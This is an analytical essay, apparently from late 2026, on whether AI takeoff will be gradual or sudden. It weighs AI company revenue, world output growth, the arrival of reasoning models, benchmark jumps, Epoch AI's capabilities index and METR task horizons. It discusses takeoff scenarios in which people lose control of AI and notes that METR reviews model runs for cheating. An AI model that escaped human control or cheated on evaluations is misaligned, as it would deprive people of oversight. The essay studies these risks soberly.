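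6 / (13 − log₁₀ R)

A ratio of 3 to 1 moves a reader from even odds to a 75% belief in gradual takeoff.

Christiano guessed that large general models would bring in about $1 billion in 2023 and grow to $10 billion within two or three years, if not faster. He had asked Yudkowsky for the same kind of advance forecast on a named measure.

### Revenue up to late 2026

The forecast was good, if anything too low. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) tracks the run rates of OpenAI and Anthropic, meaning their recent income scaled up to a full year. According to its chart, published by the research group Epoch AI, their combined run rate was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by that August. If it grew at a steady rate within each year, it passed $10 billion in the spring of 2025.

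Anthropic's revenue run rate was about $81 billion by the end of October 2026, as Ehsan (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*. OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to anonymous sources cited by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. Together these come to roughly $131 billion, but the two companies count sales through cloud providers differently. When a customer pays $100 for Anthropic's AI through a cloud provider, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and list the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of some of these sales. According to Mills (2026) in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, OpenAI's figure would be about $70 billion under Anthropic's method, which would bring the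 total to about $151 billion.

Run rates also make a growing company's revenue look higher. Anthropic calculates its run rate by multiplying the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adding monthly subscription fees multiplied by 12, so one strong month raises the whole figure. Its actual third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, is about $68 billion.

China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Omdia expects all AI software to bring in more than $200 billion in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AI Software Revenue to Top $200 Billion in 2026, Omdia Forecasts* (2026), but that category is broader than the large general models Christiano had in mind.

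Christiano thought cost might be a more reliable measure than revenue, because revenue depends on incidental details such as whether a transaction takes place within one firm or between two. The chip analyst Dylan Patel puts capital spending on AI in 2026 at a little over $1 trillion (interview in Patel 2026, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*). The table gives the likelihood ratio for each of these amounts, using both Christiano's original upper end and the $100 trillion he was also willing to allow.

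| What is counted | Dollars a year | Ratio for gradual takeoff, range up to $10 trillion | Ratio, range up to $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's guess for 2023 | 1 billion | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, late 2026 | 131 billion | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| The same, on Anthropic's accounting method | 151 billion | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| All AI software, 2026 forecast | 200 billion | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| AI capital spending, 2026 | 1 trillion | 6 | 3.5 |

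The choice of accounting method has little effect on the result, because $131 billion and $200 billion are close on a logarithmic scale. Using capital spending instead of revenue has a larger effect, but capital spending reflects what investors expect AI to earn later. Someone who believes in sudden takeoff could argue that those investors are betting on one. Revenue is the fairer test, and it favours gradual takeoff by between 2.4 and 3.5 to 1, if Christiano's way of setting up the calculation is right.

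### Whether growth slowed in 2026

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47% in the third. Four quarters of growth at 47% would still multiply revenue by more than four and a half.

OpenAI slowed more abruptly. Its sales grew 50% between the second and third quarters, as Landymore (2026) notes in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. Its run rate then stayed roughly flat for two months and ended November about 20% below the company's plan.

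The two companies' combined revenue grew from $105 billion to $131 billion in about three months. At that rate, it would multiply by 2.4 in a year, compared with 3.1 in 2024, 4.7 in 2025 and an annualized 7.5 in the first part of 2026. But three months is a short time, and 2026 as a whole looks much like 2025. Combined revenue grew 4.4-fold in the first ten months of the year.

According to an earlier forecast from Epoch AI, Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year since it first reached a run rate of $1 billion, and OpenAI 3.4-fold, but both companies reportedly expected to fall short of those trends in 2026. OpenAI probably will, but Anthropic is ahead of its trend, as its run rate grew ninefold in the first ten months, from $9 billion to $81 billion. Anthropic has warned investors that growth will slow, possibly sharply. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the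 third-quarter slowdown was probably temporary, and Anthropic's run rate rose by about 14% in October.

Part of the slowdown comes from competition, which is weak evidence about how useful AI is. Forlini attributes OpenAI's trouble partly to a disappointing model and describes customers moving to rivals. Anthropic lost about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters to lower prices and discounts. If prices fall as fast as usage rises, revenue stays flat while AI does more of the world's work. The number of customers paying Anthropic at least $100,000 rose from just over 950 to more than 11,900 in a year. That growth is more consistent with AI spreading through the economy in stages than with AI having barely affected it.

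### Does sudden takeoff predict anything about revenue?

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, replied to Christiano in the same discussion. He expected a sudden takeoff but did not regard language models as an early form of the AI that would take off. He thought Christiano was asking how much money a certain kind of software would make, noticing that expecting a sudden takeoff implies no particular answer, and then inventing one and attributing it to people who expect a sudden takeoff.

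Byrnes compared this to using the law of conservation of energy to predict the half-life of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. A physicist can use the law to calculate the total energy of the decay products, but needs other physics to find the half-life. It would be absurd to say that the law "predicts" a half-life between a femtosecond and the age of the universe, and then to count it against the law when a measurement narrows that range. Byrnes said he would likewise forecast AI revenue from other things, such as what the software can do and how large its markets are.

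Christiano replied that sudden takeoff is a claim about the order of events. If software that Byrnes does not count as AGI transforms the world first, takeoff was gradual. A believer in sudden takeoff must therefore expect either that income from weaker AI will stop growing at some point, or that AGI will arrive before weaker AI has time to transform the world. Christiano asked Byrnes where he thought the ceiling was. Someone might be certain that it lies between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, in which case nothing observed so far is evidence for either side. But Christiano saw no principled reason why weaker AI could have an impact of $1 trillion but not $10 trillion.

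Byrnes suggested that weaker AI might come to matter about as much as the internet or the car and then level off, which would be enormous by everyday standards but wouldn't change how people should think about AGI. He also doubted that anyone had learned anything from AI's first billion dollars in revenue. He thought it had long been obvious that AI short of AGI could earn that much, since the translation industry alone was supposedly worth $60 billion a year and tourists had been using poor machine translation since the 1990s. Christiano disagreed, saying it had been unclear beforehand whether a model trained to imitate human text could handle customer support or write code well enough to help programmers.

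The same formula can account for Byrnes's objection. If everybody already expected revenue to reach $1 billion, the sudden view's range should start at that figure, which is four factors of ten below $10 trillion. Revenue of $131 billion then favours gradual takeoff by 2.1 to 1 instead of 3.2 to 1, which weakens the evidence to about one bit.

Christiano admitted that, on his reckoning, evidence of this kind could never favour sudden takeoff, and he thought this was unavoidable. Suppose Alice says the world will end at one o'clock, and Bob says it will end at a random moment between noon and one. Every minute that passes without the world ending makes Bob's view less likely, and only an early end would support it. The sudden view is like Bob's because it allows for takeoff at revenues where the gradual view does not.

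The comparison is sound, but it depends heavily on Bob having named a specific hour. Each uneventful year is a little evidence against the view that takeoff could have come at any time since 2010, but very little against the view that it will come whenever somebody discovers a missing ingredient, at a date nobody can predict. Byrnes's view is closer to the second. He defined a sudden takeoff as one in which less than two years pass between most experts knowing how AGI works and explosive growth. He thought current models could not invent useful new concepts, notice contradictions in their beliefs, and permanently keep the corrections reliably enough to repeat the process without limit. An AI that could do this might improve very fast, regardless of how much money chatbots had earned beforehand.

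Rising revenue is much stronger evidence against one version of sudden takeoff than against another. The old picture, in which a small team builds a superhuman AI while the rest of the economy pays no attention, has lost most of its support, because AI is now an industry that earns well over $100 billion a year and attracts wide attention. In Byrnes's version, that industry is large but the decisive step comes from some other method, so his version has lost little support. Christiano's ratio of about 3 to 1 is an average over versions like these, and it is too high for the version that defenders of sudden takeoff now hold.

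### World output has not accelerated

Christiano defined gradual takeoff in terms of world output, which must double over four years before it first doubles in one. Since 2023, the economy has kept growing at its ordinary rate. Christiano had expected AI capable of producing something like 50% annual growth to arrive years before AI capable of producing 100%, so that the most powerful systems would emerge in a world where strange things were already happening. Critics point out that the world has not changed to that degree. They argue that if takeoff has already begun, it is the kind Christiano would have called fast, and if it has not, there is little evidence so far of how fast it will be.

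AI has affected growth so far mainly because companies are building so much infrastructure for it. Dylan Patel says this infrastructure accounted for most American economic growth in 2025. That growth reflects demand for data centres and power plants, and a railway boom would look similar in the statistics. We can't yet tell from it how much the AI in those data centres produces.

Revenue gives a rough ceiling on that contribution. OpenAI and Anthropic added about $100 billion to their combined run rate in the first ten months of 2026, which is less than 0.1% of annual world output of more than $100 trillion. Customers presumably gain more than they pay, but even if they gained ten times as much, AI would have added less than one percentage point to growth, whereas a four-year doubling requires about sixteen points above the present rate.

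A four-year doubling of world output could begin with an ordinary year, which weakens the objection that no such doubling has begun. If output rose by 3% in 2026, 10% in 2027, 25% in 2028 and 45% in 2029, it would double in four years. The first clear sign would be a year of about 10% growth, the signal Christiano proposed in 2021. While AI revenue is only about 0.1% of world output, both views predict ordinary growth, so seeing it favours neither.

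The revenue figures themselves pose a more awkward problem for gradualists. In the same simple economy, AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, human output is fixed at 1, and AI output a grows g-fold each year. Total output starts its first one-year doubling when 1 + ga = 2(1 + a), which means a = 1/(g − 2). For total output to have also doubled over the previous four years, a must be at least about 1 by then, so g can be no more than about 3. If human output grows by 2.8% a year, the limit rises only to about 3.2.

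If AI output grows faster than that right up to the end, takeoff counts as sudden on Christiano's output test. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew by a factor of 3.1 in 2024, just under the limit, and 4.7 in 2025, well over it. Since August it has grown at a rate of 2.4 times a year, which is under the limit again. Under Christiano's revenue argument, every rise in revenue supports gradual takeoff, but his definition requires the rise to be slow enough to show up in the rest of the economy. By that definition, the slowdown of late 2026 would support the gradual view if it lasts.

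Revenue is an imperfect stand-in for output, and AI is not yet a perfect substitute for anyone, so the limit is only rough. Growth rates also tend to fall as companies get larger. Even so, the two tests conflict, since revenue measures whether AI matters before it is superhuman and output measures whether it matters for long enough.

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has argued that world output is the wrong thing to watch. He cares whether, before people lose control of AI, there are smaller failures to learn from, many different AI systems controlled by many different groups, and widespread alarm. All of this could happen without output accelerating if companies need years to put new AI to use. In one of his scenarios, annual growth goes from 3% to 300% without passing through 30%, but by then everybody has been worried about AI for some time, and weaker systems have been earning huge profits.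 He would call that takeoff gradual, although it fails Christiano's test.

Kokotajlo also cites European colonisation. By 1700, Europeans ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, long before world economic growth visibly picked up. One reader replied that the growth had been visible in the right countries. Britain's population grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, compared with 0.08% or 0.09% for the world, and then by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. Kokotajlo accepted that this weakened his example. The output of a few leading countries or industries may therefore be a better test for AI, since it should accelerate before world output does.

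### Short timelines or gradual takeoff

In 2021, Kokotajlo reasoned that if human-level AI were to arrive in 2030, then on Christiano's view the world economy should double in 2029, should have doubled between 2025 and 2028, and should probably already be growing faster. Growth was not speeding up, so one could conclude either that human-level AI would not arrive by 2030 or that takeoff would not be gradual. Kokotajlo said that Christiano and Cotra mostly drew the first conclusion and he mostly drew the second, though all three drew both to some extent. He also understood Christiano to think that takeoff would probably be fast if AGI came within ten years.

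The conclusion a person draws depends on their prior beliefs. Suppose, for illustration, that flat growth rules out the combination of short timelines and gradual takeoff, and supports the other three combinations equally. The table shows how this observation affects three people who treat timelines and takeoff speed as independent.

| Belief before | Short timelines, after | Gradual takeoff, after |
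|---|---|---|
| Short timelines 50%, gradual takeoff 50% | 33% | 33% |
| Short timelines 80%, gradual takeoff 50% | 67% | 17% |
| Short timelines 50%, gradual takeoff 80% | 17% | 67% |

The second person, who was confident of short timelines, becomes much less confident in gradual takeoff, while the third gives up short timelines instead. Both reason correctly, and each could cite the same growth figures against the other's view.

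This complicates the evidence from revenue, because rising revenue also supports short timelines. Christiano said in 2023 that the rapid growth of income and investment was almost certain if large deep-learning systems were going to transform the world, and had at most about a 25% chance otherwise, a likelihood ratio of at least 4 to 1. He had raised his own probability from 25% to 50% that scaling up deep learning would soon lead to transformation. Rising revenue is therefore direct evidence for gradual takeoff, but it is also evidence that powerful AI will come sooner, which would leave less time for output to double over four years first.

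The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic would grow from $131 billion to $10 trillion by late 2031 at the pace of the last few months, or by autumn 2029 if growth returned to its 2025 pace. Christiano expected revenue in the tens of trillions of dollars before explosive growth. Someone who now expects vastly superhuman AI by 2028 must therefore expect either that revenue will grow even faster than it did in 2025 or that takeoff will begin while AI revenue is much lower than the gradual view requires.

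## Reasoning models: a jump or the trend continued, 2024–2025

The evidence from revenue depends on AI companies continuing to find useful improvements, and in late 2024 many people in the industry doubted that they would. In November, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that gains from scaling up pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, had levelled off. Altman replied on social media that there was no wall. A December press article, *OpenAI's o3 model aced a test of AI reasoning*, described the field as "reckoning with a slower pace of progress" than in 2023.

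Most of the argument was about timelines, but a plateau was also consistent with Byrnes's version of the sudden-takeoff view. A gradualist had to expect a new method to take over soon, because money and competition were still growing. François Chollet, who designed the reasoning test ARC-AGI in 2019, thought larger versions of GPT-4 would never have been enough. "Further progress is about new ideas," he wrote in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). The missing-ingredient view depends on this premise, though Chollet drew no conclusion about takeoff from it.

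Judging by scores compiled later, the slowdown was over before the newspapers reported it. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index. The best score on the index rose by only 0.3 points in the year after GPT-4's release in March 2023, then by almost eight points between February and October 2024, without any contribution from reasoning models. OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, and it scored two points above the trend for models of its kind. But the index tracks progress by date, and the complaint was about how much improvement each extra dollar of training bought, so GPT-4.5 could still have been poor value.

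### How reasoning models learn

A reasoning model starts as a pre-trained language model. Its developer then gives it problems whose answers a program can check, such as math questions with known answers or coding tasks with tests. The model attempts each problem many times, writing out its reasoning. The program checks the final answers, and the training algorithm makes reasoning that led to right answers more likely and reasoning that led to wrong ones less likely. The process then repeats with new problems.

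OpenAI kept the details of its method private, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published its own in January 2025. DeepSeek's algorithm compares each attempt with the others at the same problem. If attempt i earns a reward rᵢ, it gets the weight

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem, and the two correct ones get a reward of 1 while the rest get 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore works only on problems the model already solves occasionally. A weak language model would gain little from it, and a stronger one might gain a lot. This is one way steady progress in pre-training could lead to a sudden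 improvement.

DeepSeek showed in January 2025 that reasoning models can be trained without reasoning examples written and labelled by human experts. Chollet had guessed a month earlier that such models relied on these examples. As DeepSeek trained one model without them, the model's score on the AIME, a hard American school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and its answers grew longer.

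### Why more computation at answering time helps

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it writes, so it does more computation on a problem when it writes out longer working. The model can use the extra computation to split the problem into easier steps, check them, and go back when something looks wrong. In the earlier example of 20-step problems, a model with 90% accuracy per step solved 12% of them. If it catches and corrects half its mistakes, it solves 36%. If it catches and corrects nine in ten, it solves 82%.

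A developer can also have the model attempt a problem many times and submit the most common answer. If the right answer comes up in 40% of attempts and no wrong answer comes up in more than 20%, the most common answer among several hundred attempts is almost certain to be right. The method fails when the model gives a particular wrong answer more often than the right one, because more attempts then make that wrong answer more likely to be submitted.

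Both methods have diminishing returns. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the ARC-AGI tests, tested OpenAI's o3 on the same 100 puzzles with 6 attempts per puzzle and with 1,024. The larger run used about 172 times as much computation and raised the score from 75.7% to 87.5%, or about 1.6 percentage points for each doubling of computation.

### The results that looked like jumps

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024, and the full o1 in December. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems in that year's AIME, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem and 83% when it submitted the most common of 64 answers.

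On 20 December OpenAI announced o3, which did even better on two tests that had been chosen for their difficulty. In one of them, ARC-AGI, each puzzle shows a few examples of a coloured grid before and after some transformation, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. o3 scored 75.7%, which ARC Prize called a "surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities". ARC Prize said that all intuitions about AI would have to change, but also that o3 was not AGI and still failed some very easy puzzles.

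Running o3 on the puzzles cost far more than paying people to solve them, which ARC Prize had done for about $5 a puzzle. On the day of the announcement, Willison (2024) reported in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* that the cheaper mode had cost $6,677 for 400 puzzles, or about $17 each. A few months later, Data Phoenix put the cost at around $200 a puzzle, using the price of a different OpenAI model. ARC Prize has since revised the figure to about $27 a puzzle, and lists the expensive mode at $4,560.

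FrontierMath, the other test, contains original problems by professional mathematicians that can take a specialist hours or days. When Epoch AI introduced it in November 2024, the best models solved less than 2% of it. Six weeks later, OpenAI reported that o3 solved 25.2%. The Decoder reported that it became public the same day that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI later admitted, in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, that many of the mathematicians who contributed problems had not known the details of this arrangement.

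Both results came from versions of o3 that differed from the one customers could later use. OpenAI had used 75% of the test's public training puzzles to train the version that ARC Prize tested, and confirmed in April 2025 that the released o3 was a different model. That month Epoch AI measured the released model at about 10% on FrontierMath, which was still five times the previous record. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* points out that the set of problems had also changed since the earlier o3 result.

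It is also hard to tell how much mathematical skill a FrontierMath score represents. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* argues that some of the problems turned out to need few ideas, so an AI could solve them with knowledge and calculation. A later rise from 30% to 60% might then reflect a small improvement on similar problems or a new ability to do research-level reasoning, and outsiders cannot tell which because they cannot see the problems.

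The size of o3's jump on ARC-AGI depends on the choice of trend. Language models had gained five points in four years, and at that rate they would have reached o3's 75.7% around 2080. But a simple program that tries combinations of basic operations could already score up to 50%, and a combination of low-compute entries to ARC Prize's own contest reached 81% on a separate set of puzzles. The jump was therefore enormous for language models, but modest or absent compared with the best available method. Christiano and Yudkowsky had the same difficulty choosing a trend for Go. The language-model trend is more relevant to general-purpose AI, since the contest entries could only solve ARC puzzles, but the 2080 date is a poor measure of the jump because it comes from extending a straight line from scores near the bottom of a percentage scale.

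### Both benchmarks by late 2026

AI has now nearly solved both tests. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model it released in September 2026, reports a score of 98.5% on the original ARC-AGI. It also reports a score of 97.6%, or 40 of the 41 unpublished problems, on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of especially hard problems that Epoch AI added later.

Scores rose to 97.6% in several stages. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set a Tier 4 record of 10% in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% in March 2026. In June, Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of FrontierMath's problems because of errors. Every model's score then rose (Digital Applied, 2026), so part of the later increase came from these corrections. OpenAI's access to many of the problems seems to have mattered less. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record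 on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the Tier 4 problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could not, a difference small enough to be chance.

ARC Prize has twice replaced its test with a harder one. When ARC-AGI-2 appeared in March 2025, the best reasoning models scored between 0% and an estimated 4%. Astra scores 95.0%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in December 2026 four teams in ARC Prize's contest passed 85% with programs that run offline, and that the winner reached 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner.

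ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, tests AI models on small games without telling them the rules or the goal. That spring GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software and 99.9% with software that let it keep its earlier reasoning between moves. It needed fewer moves than the typical human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* again describes a "step-function change".

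Two intermediate results make the step look less abrupt. OpenAI's comparison gives 7.8% for its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, both from July. The testing software also accounts for part of the rise, since OpenAI found that changing two settings tripled Sol's score. Across all companies, the best score rose very fast, from almost nothing to nearly perfect in about five months, but not in a single leap.

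### The gradual and the sudden reading

On the gradual reading, reasoning was one more method in a long series. Better chips, training data and algorithms each give a burst of progress that later fades. The next burst usually begins before the last is exhausted, so many of them add up to a steady trend. Reasoning also came from the most crowded and best-funded line of AI research, where Christiano had said to expect it.

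OpenAI's rivals caught up quickly. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, four months after o1-preview and five weeks after the full o1. On Epoch AI's index, R1 scored 139.7, above o1-preview's 135.8 and below o1's 142.7. Google released a reasoning model the day after R1, and Anthropic released one in February. By the end of March, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score on the index. A half-year advantage would not let one company leave the rest of the world behind unless the method were powerful enough to give it a decisive lead in that time.

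The argument for a sudden takeoff starts from how little was needed to produce the gain. DeepSeek built R1 on the same pre-trained model as its ordinary chatbot, V3, which had scored 133.1 a month earlier. The reasoning training added 6.6 points, about as much as the leading non-reasoning models had been gaining in a year. One change of method improved results in mathematics, programming and abstract puzzles within months, and neither scaling laws nor benchmark trends had predicted when the improvement would come or how large it would be. Another change could produce a similar jump in models that are already more dangerous, and quick copying by competitors would then only mean that several companies had the dangerous system.

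The cost of getting answers from reasoning models supports both the gradual and the sudden reading. A developer can spend thousands of dollars per puzzle to preview next year's abilities, long before anyone can afford to use them widely. This is the kind of warning gradualists want. But once a model exists, its owner can also multiply its computation overnight, without a new training run that outsiders might notice.

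Results on ARC-AGI and FrontierMath cannot show whether reasoning models were a jump or continued the trend, because researchers designed both tests to be too hard for existing AI. Scores on such tests start near zero, so the first success tends to look like a jump. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) adds that reasoning models were still strong mainly where they had plenty of relevant knowledge, and that this had led to new kinds of contamination, in which a benchmark's material influences the models it is supposed to test. A fairer comparison needs many tests at once.

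### How a capabilities index works

Epoch AI introduced its index in October 2025 because models kept reaching the ceiling of individual benchmarks. Few tests are informative about both GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5, because most are too hard for the first or too easy for the second. But each shares informative tests with models in between, and Epoch can use these overlaps to place all of them on one scale.

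The underlying idea comes from educational testing. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI uses it to build a separate index for mathematics, where the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. With a = 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. A model two units above the difficulty succeeds 88% of the time, and one two units below it succeeds 12% of the time. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that together best reproduce all the known results. The main index likewise fits an S-shaped curve to the scores on each benchmark.

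The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. This method removes the distortion that made o3 look decades early, which arises because moving from 1% to 5% on a test can take as much extra ability as moving from 50% to 84%. It also averages narrow jumps with other results, so the index will usually look smoother than its parts. A point on the index doesn't correspond to a fixed real-world effect, so the index, like the hidden score in Alexander's illustration, can rise in a straight line while AI's effects do not.

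### A small jump and a steeper slope

A jump raises a trend line once without changing its slope. If a new method puts AI nine months ahead of the old trend and changes nothing else, AI is still nine months ahead ten years later. A steeper slope may be invisible at first, but the gap between the new trend and the old one keeps growing.

Epoch AI's analysis finds partly a jump and partly a continuation of the trend. It fits one straight line to the record-setting ordinary models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, which gained about 6 points a year, and another to the record-setting reasoning models from o1-mini onwards, which gained 14. The table compares several models with both lines. Values for the old trend after February 2025 are extrapolated at the same slope.

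| Model | Released | Index score | Old trend | Reasoning trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 123.0 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 129.2 | – |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 132.6 | 137.3 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 134.3 | 141.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 134.9 | 142.3 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 | 135.6 | 143.8 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 136.4 | 145.7 |
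| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 143.7 | 162.0 |

When o1-mini appeared, the two lines were 4.7 points apart, or about nine months of progress at the old rate. That gap may overstate the surprise, because o1-mini's score was within the range expected to contain nine out of ten new record-holders under the old trend. The full o1 was the first model clearly outside that range, about sixteen months ahead of the old trend. By comparison, Christiano eventually estimated that AlphaGo's successor was about ten years ahead of the trend in Go.

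By June 2026 the lines were 18 points apart. The original jump accounts for about a quarter of that gap and the steeper slope for the rest. Progress became roughly twice as fast and stayed that way, so neither "the trend continued" nor "a jump" describes it well.

An earlier Epoch AI analysis, using data up to December 2025, is weak evidence that something other than reasoning caused the speed-up. It dates the change to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model, with a 90% confidence interval ending in August 2024. But it required the two trend lines to meet, so it could show a bend but not a jump. The separate lines in the later analysis cross in about February 2024, so requiring them to meet puts the change months too early. The ordinary models' recovery from their flat year also makes the estimated date earlier.

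The speed-up itself is better established, but not certain. In the earlier analysis, a line with a bend fitted better than a single straight line in 80% to 90% of random resamplings of the data, depending on the criterion. The rate of progress rose by an estimated factor of 1.85, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3.1. Both analyses rest on about twenty record-setting models.

For its April 2026 report, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to early data on four measures of AI progress and checked how well each predicted later scores, mainly those of the next six months. Progress had sped up on three of the measures: the general index, the mathematics index, and the length of task that AI can complete. On these three, separate lines for ordinary and reasoning models predicted best overall. Several smoothly accelerating curves did almost as well, so the data do not rule out that progress was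 speeding up all along and that reasoning models were only the latest part of that acceleration.

The fourth measure, WeirdML, did not speed up. It gives a model unusual machine-learning problems and five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. WeirdML had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so a change would have been hard to detect. But developers had not been training models for such conditions, while they had trained them heavily for mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that skills that are harder to check may not have improved as much.

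### What the speed-up says about takeoff

The timing of the acceleration is evidence against the worry that AI had begun to speed up its own development. Matheus Popst, commenting on the Alignment Forum, argued that the acceleration came at least 18 months before AI coding tools gave researchers much help. He suggested instead that companies were scaling up reinforcement learning, an expensive method, from a very low base. A company that uses a tiny share of its computing power for reinforcement learning can increase that share tenfold several times in quick succession, but not once the share is large. If he is right, progress should slow again, but it had not done so by late 2026.

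Neither side had forecast that the rate of benchmark progress would double in 2024. In September of that year, a gradualist might have put the chance of a doubling within two years at one in four. A believer in sudden takeoff had no theory of benchmark slopes, and so had little reason to give a different number. The likelihood ratio for the speed-up is therefore close to 1 to 1. Rivals' quick copying of the method is slightly stronger evidence, and it favours gradual takeoff, because Christiano expected competition to keep leads short, while Yudkowsky allowed for a decisive system that nobody else had.

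The speed-up matters more for how long a takeoff would last. If the slope stays at 14 points a year instead of 6, AI will cover any distance on the scale in less than half the time, including whatever distance separates useful AI from uncontrollable AI. That leaves less time in which Christiano's economic effects could appear, even if the line never jumps again.

Yudkowsky's complaint about smooth curves found afterwards applies to all of this evidence, because Epoch AI built the index and chose the two lines after the events. Scores from the months since then are a better test. Epoch AI fitted its reasoning trend to records up to June 2026, and the line implied a score of about 168 for early November, with a 90% range from 164 to 174. Progress fell behind at first, and no model in Epoch AI's data beat Claude Fable 5 in the nine weeks after its release. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in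 *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had reached 166 by late October, behind GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which were tied for first. Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 174, at the top of the range.

That is six points above the line, or about five months ahead of it, and at the edge of the forecast range. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, compare the score with the "pre-Astra trend", which leaves open whether an even steeper trend began in September. A second bend within two years would make smooth acceleration more plausible than a one-time gain from reasoning, but a single score at the edge of a forecast is not enough to establish that. More scores may not settle the question quickly, because the strongest models now get nearly everything right on many older tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving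 rapidly*, report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

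## Task time horizons and their extrapolation, 2025–2026

Points on Epoch AI's index do not correspond to a fixed amount of useful work, which limits their use in forecasting. In March 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, proposed a measure in hours instead. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defined an AI's 50% time horizon as the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the AI completes with a 50% success rate. It reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. This trend is roughly a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and people on both sides of the takeoff debate soon began to extend it.

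### How METR measures a time horizon

METR began with about 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. They take a person anywhere from seconds to many hours. In one of the longer tasks, described on the blog emptysqua.re, a specialist needs about eight hours to speed up a Python program by using a graphics processor. Each task has a clear goal, and a program can score the result.

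METR then paid professionals, who averaged about five years of relevant experience, to do the tasks as quickly as they could. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates as it measures new models. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For tasks without reliable times, METR used experts' estimates.

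An AI model attempts each task six times, with software that lets it use tools. Reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. METR then fits a curve for the probability p that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person time t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of t. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the time horizon. The number k determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

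METR first estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%, according to *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread (tdo, 2025). Those two points imply that k is about 0.8. On the resulting curve, GPT-5 has an 89% chance of completing a ten-minute task and a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

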